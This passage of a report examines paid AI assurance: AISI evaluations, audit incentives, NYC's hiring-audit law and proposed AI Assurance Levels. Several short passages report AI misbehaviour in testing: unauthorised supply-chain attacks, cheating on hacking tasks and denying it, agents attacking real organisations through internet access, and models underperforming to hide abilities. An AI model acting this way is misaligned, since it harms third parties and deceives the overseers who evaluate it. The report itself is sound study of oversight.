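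An employer thinking of buying this tool should therefore ask for the bias audit first. A controls report covering several months would then help show whether the vendor keeps testing and acts on the results.

### What the AI Security Institute tests

AISI would not examine the CV-screening tool. DSIT says AISI's work covers security risks from advanced AI and the evaluations that developers carry out, not assurance across the whole AI supply chain.

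Much of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) published work is on hacking. Evaluators give a model a computer environment and a goal, such as getting through a simulated company network, and record how far it gets. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations. Other teams study whether models can help with dangerous biology or chemistry, and whether attackers can get around a model's safeguards. AISI also tests whether models would sabotage safety research. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

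The scores need careful interpretation. AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured ability, so a low score may partly reflect a low limit. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in one AISI study cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Evaluators therefore read records of what an agent did as well as counting its successes, and AISI has released software to help with this.

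AISI needs no permission to test models that anyone can download. It found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It has no legal power to demand access to unreleased closed models, so it depends on the developers' goodwill to test them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

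The weakness of this arrangement became clear in September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies released on 22 September. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays a report that the US had dropped the request by 11 October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Access can also be too limited to be useful. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that outside evaluators in general often get limited access to models, little information and little time.

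The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not issue certificates or decide whether a company may release a model. It shares findings with developers so they can strengthen their safeguards, and it publishes test results, research papers, software and a Frontier AI Trends Report. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, though the practices it works out with them could later feed into formal standards.

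In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to act against real people and organisations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring, and was able to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October. Anyone who does this work needs to be good at containing a model as well as testing it.

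### AISI's links to the commercial market

In 2024 DSIT promised to work with AISI on the research, development and adoption of AI assurance. The most useful result for assurance firms so far is probably Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. AISI has also worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to pilot secure environments for evaluating AI. These could help assessors whose clients are reluctant to share confidential data or models. And AISI has published research with Irregular, a private company that tests AI for security risks.

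AISI's grants are mainly for research. The institute offered up to £200,000 per project for work on making society more resilient to AI, and chose 20 recipients in 2025. The Alignment Project, a funding programme it runs with partners, announced support for 60 projects in February 2026, with total funding of £27 million. An assurance firm with a research idea might benefit from these grants, but they don't create regular customers. AISI's role in NPL's Centre for AI Measurement is unclear, since no post on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announces one.

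Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to do more for the market, for instance by helping to set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that ministers would first have to widen its remit.

AISI's main technical posts are for research scientists, engineers who build and run evaluations, red-teamers, and specialists in cyber security, chemistry and biology. These jobs require strong programming and research skills, or deep expertise in one of these risk areas, and an audit qualification would add little. AISI pays less than the private sector, but few other employers can offer as much access to unreleased models. People who want similar work outside government could look at evaluation companies such as Apollo Research. For either route, Inspect is a good tool for building a first evaluation to publish.

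## Does paid assurance make AI safer or only document compliance?

There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems cause less harm after an outside firm has checked them. Most of the useful evidence comes from other industries, one city's law on hiring software, and a few tests on frontier models. This evidence suggests that paid assurance can make AI safer, but probably won't if the company under review picks the assessor, controls what the assessor sees, and faces no consequences for a bad result.

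### The arguments on each side

Sceptics doubt that paid assurance makes AI safer because the client chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor who reports bad news may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. The client also decides what to share with the assessor and can usually ignore the findings. If the assessor checks against a management standard, a company with an unsafe model may pass because its paperwork is good. Many buyers mainly want to protect their reputation, and a favourable report does that whether or not the system is safe. Assurance could even do harm if customers see a certificate and stop making their own checks.

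Sceptics can point to some strong examples from other industries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. The paper also blames the 737 MAX disasters partly on letting Boeing certify too much of its own work.

Defenders of assurance reply that without outside checks, much of the testing would never happen. A developer in a hurry to release a model has reasons to narrow the tests or sign them off early, and people who have worked on a model for months may not notice its faults. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK and US government institutes found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. When results are published, a hospital can also refuse to buy a system that failed, and a regulator can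 ask what the developer did about it. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Brundage suggests that insurers could require audits before covering businesses that rely on AI.

A safety check can still work when the company being checked pays for it. Manufacturers have long paid Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, because people avoid products without a mark they trust.

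But not all the favourable examples support paid assurance. The government institutes are publicly funded, so their success is evidence for outside testing in general. Aviation has a strong safety record, but unlike a voluntary audit of a chatbot, its outside approval of designs is combined with mandatory incident reporting and, in some cases, criminal liability.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

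The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants normally chose and paid these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

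For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff then repeated the measurements at a sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution modestly, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator.

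The conflict of interest is much the same in AI, but the remedy would be harder to copy. A backcheck can expose a falsified chimney reading because a second team with the same instruments should get a similar result. But two teams testing a chatbot may honestly disagree, because they choose different prompts and have no agreed limit to test against. Backchecks could work for narrow measurements such as a hiring tool's impact ratio, but not for a general verdict that a model is safe.

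Gujarat also had a regulator that received the reports and could punish the plants, whereas many AI assurance reports go only to the client. The researchers changed several things at once, so their results don't show how well a central fund would work without backchecks. A voluntary market could hardly adopt random assignment, since a company that disliked its auditor could skip the audit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest other sources of money: insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, or the businesses that use the models. They don't yet recommend one, because there is little evidence on which would work best, but they call for progress by the end of 2026. A code of ethics like the one the UK Consortium is drafting could require auditors to disclose who pays them. Disclosure would be useful but would leave the incentive in place.

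### What happens when a law requires audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that play a large part in a decision. Each employer judges whether its own tool does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer is ignoring the law or is exempt from it, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Most of the published audits showed impact ratios above the 0.8 rule of thumb. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspected that employers with worse results had kept them private,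 because publishing evidence of discrimination could invite a lawsuit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city agency had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's own statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. A complaints-based system is least likely to catch those employers, because applicants don't know there is anything to complain about. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises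 Improvements*, so enforcement may have improved since.

New York's experience is stronger evidence against this particular law than against auditing. An employer gained little by publishing an audit and risked a lawsuit if the result was bad. There might have been many more audits if the law had named the tools it covered and an agency had looked for them.

The EU AI Act is a larger source of demand, but much of the work it creates will be internal. Companies must complete a conformity assessment before they sell high-risk AI systems in the EU. Article 43 lets most sellers of stand-alone systems, including hiring tools, do this themselves. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, along with products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. Many sellers will still pay for advice or a second opinion, but they can choose how much to buy.

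The Act's rules were originally due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, so some of the hiring that depends on the Act will probably come later than older career guides suggest.

### What an assessor can find with different kinds of access

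An auditor who saw only the documents for the CV-screening tool could learn whether the vendor has a policy on bias, who approved the tool and what results the vendor reported from its own tests. The auditor might notice a missing test or contradictory records, but would have to trust that the tests happened as described.

With query access, the auditor can send the tool thousands of CVs and look at the scores. If changing only the applicant's name changes the score, the tool has a problem that no policy document would reveal. The auditor may still not know the cause, or whether employers are using the same version.

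Full internal access would let the auditor examine the training data and the model, rerun the vendor's tests and interview its engineers. The auditor might discover that the tool had learned from years of biased hiring decisions, or that the vendor had run six bias tests and reported only the best result.

Internal access is even more important for frontier models, which may perform badly on a test to hide what they can do. Auditors also need to test versions without safeguards, to see what a user could do after getting around the safeguards.

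Developers have commercial and security reasons for refusing such access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, to protect trade secrets. If an evaluator sees everything but publishes only what the company allows, the company may learn a lot, but the public will learn much less.

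Secure enclaves could ease some of these worries. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe OpenMined's 2024 pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic. Each side provided a fake version of its material so a researcher could write a test without seeing the original. After both sides had read and approved the test's code, the enclave ran it on the actual model and data and returned the results only to the people entitled to them.

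The pilot used public stand-ins for anything secret. GPT-2, an old model, replaced Anthropic's, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced AISI's. The pilot took 28 minutes, but moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial in which two outside groups tested a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unpublished prompts. The groups could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. This setup removes a good reason for refusing access and stops a developer from training its model on the test questions. But the developer still has to agree to the test, and an auditor can't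 learn from an enclave test how the company decides whether a model is safe to release.

Even with full access, an auditor can use a poor method. DSIT cites a finding that 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics. It comes from a World Privacy Forum review of 18 tools, mostly frameworks and guidance from governments and international bodies. The Forum found seven that mentioned or recommended at least one measure it considered faulty. One was the 0.8 rule of thumb when used outside US employment, the field it was written for. Others were SHAP and LIME, two popular techniques for explaining a model's output, which can mislead. The review didn't examine how often commercial auditors make these mistakes, but it does show that an auditor can follow official guidance carefully and still measure the wrong thing.

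### The proposal for AI Assurance Levels

The most detailed plan for better audits comes from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and 47 co-authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Brundage leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the institute plans some pilots but isn't trying to become the auditor.

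Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how far to trust the auditor's conclusion:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take skilled testing to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
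| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, incident records and interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
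| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspections at short notice and checks on the hardware itself | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The authors call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They think AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. AAL-4 is meant for situations as serious as verifying an agreement between the US and China.

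The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for now. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, compare its decisions with its policies and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, the reform the Gujarat experiment most clearly supports.

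Most current assessments fall short of even the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users, work under confidential contracts and test a model only once, though companies keep changing it. An auditor could therefore assess a company's main chatbot correctly but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. Few evaluators look at how a company makes decisions, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) also judged external reviews "far from independent".

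The small number of evaluators is another constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI. A field that small would struggle to audit every developer to a high level of assurance, and one person with the right technical skills could make a noticeable difference to it.

The levels measure confidence in a conclusion, so auditors could report with high confidence that a company follows a weak policy. The authors recognise this and say that audits need meaningful standards. Some of them also have an interest in the plan because they work for organisations that evaluate models. Two work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance firm that has donated to AVERI. These interests are no reason to dismiss the proposal, and the authors are unusually frank about what each level can miss for people who might sell the service.

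The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, takes the narrower view that outside assessments complement a developer's internal ones. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits can't replace internal work, but they want auditors to examine the whole company and choose their own methods. That would leave a developer with much less control than it has when it commissions an extra test.

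### Audits so far, and the first laws to require them

At least one developer has had an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level. The evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR saw some confidential material and could say publicly whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable. No developer seems to have completed an AAL-2 audit since the proposal came out.

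*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The companies will also write their own minimum internal standards for safety controls, which they have until 31 January 2027 to put in place. An auditor hired in December may therefore have to wait a month for standards to check against.

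Avani Desai, who heads an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. The firm would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair. Brundage and colleagues propose a body, similar to the one that oversees US financial auditors, that could inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation.

An Illinois law, SB 315, now requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must also write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, though they could easily follow an undemanding one.

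Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit". The law defines this as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so the register is for compliance auditors more than for people who test models. OpenAI supported the legislation, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own rules before national and international standards had settled.

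Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using independent external evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, one for models that are comparably safe to one already assessed and one for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could apply often. The UK does not appear to have a comparable requirement, so British auditors who want to examine a frontier company will need the company's consent or the backing of a foreign law.
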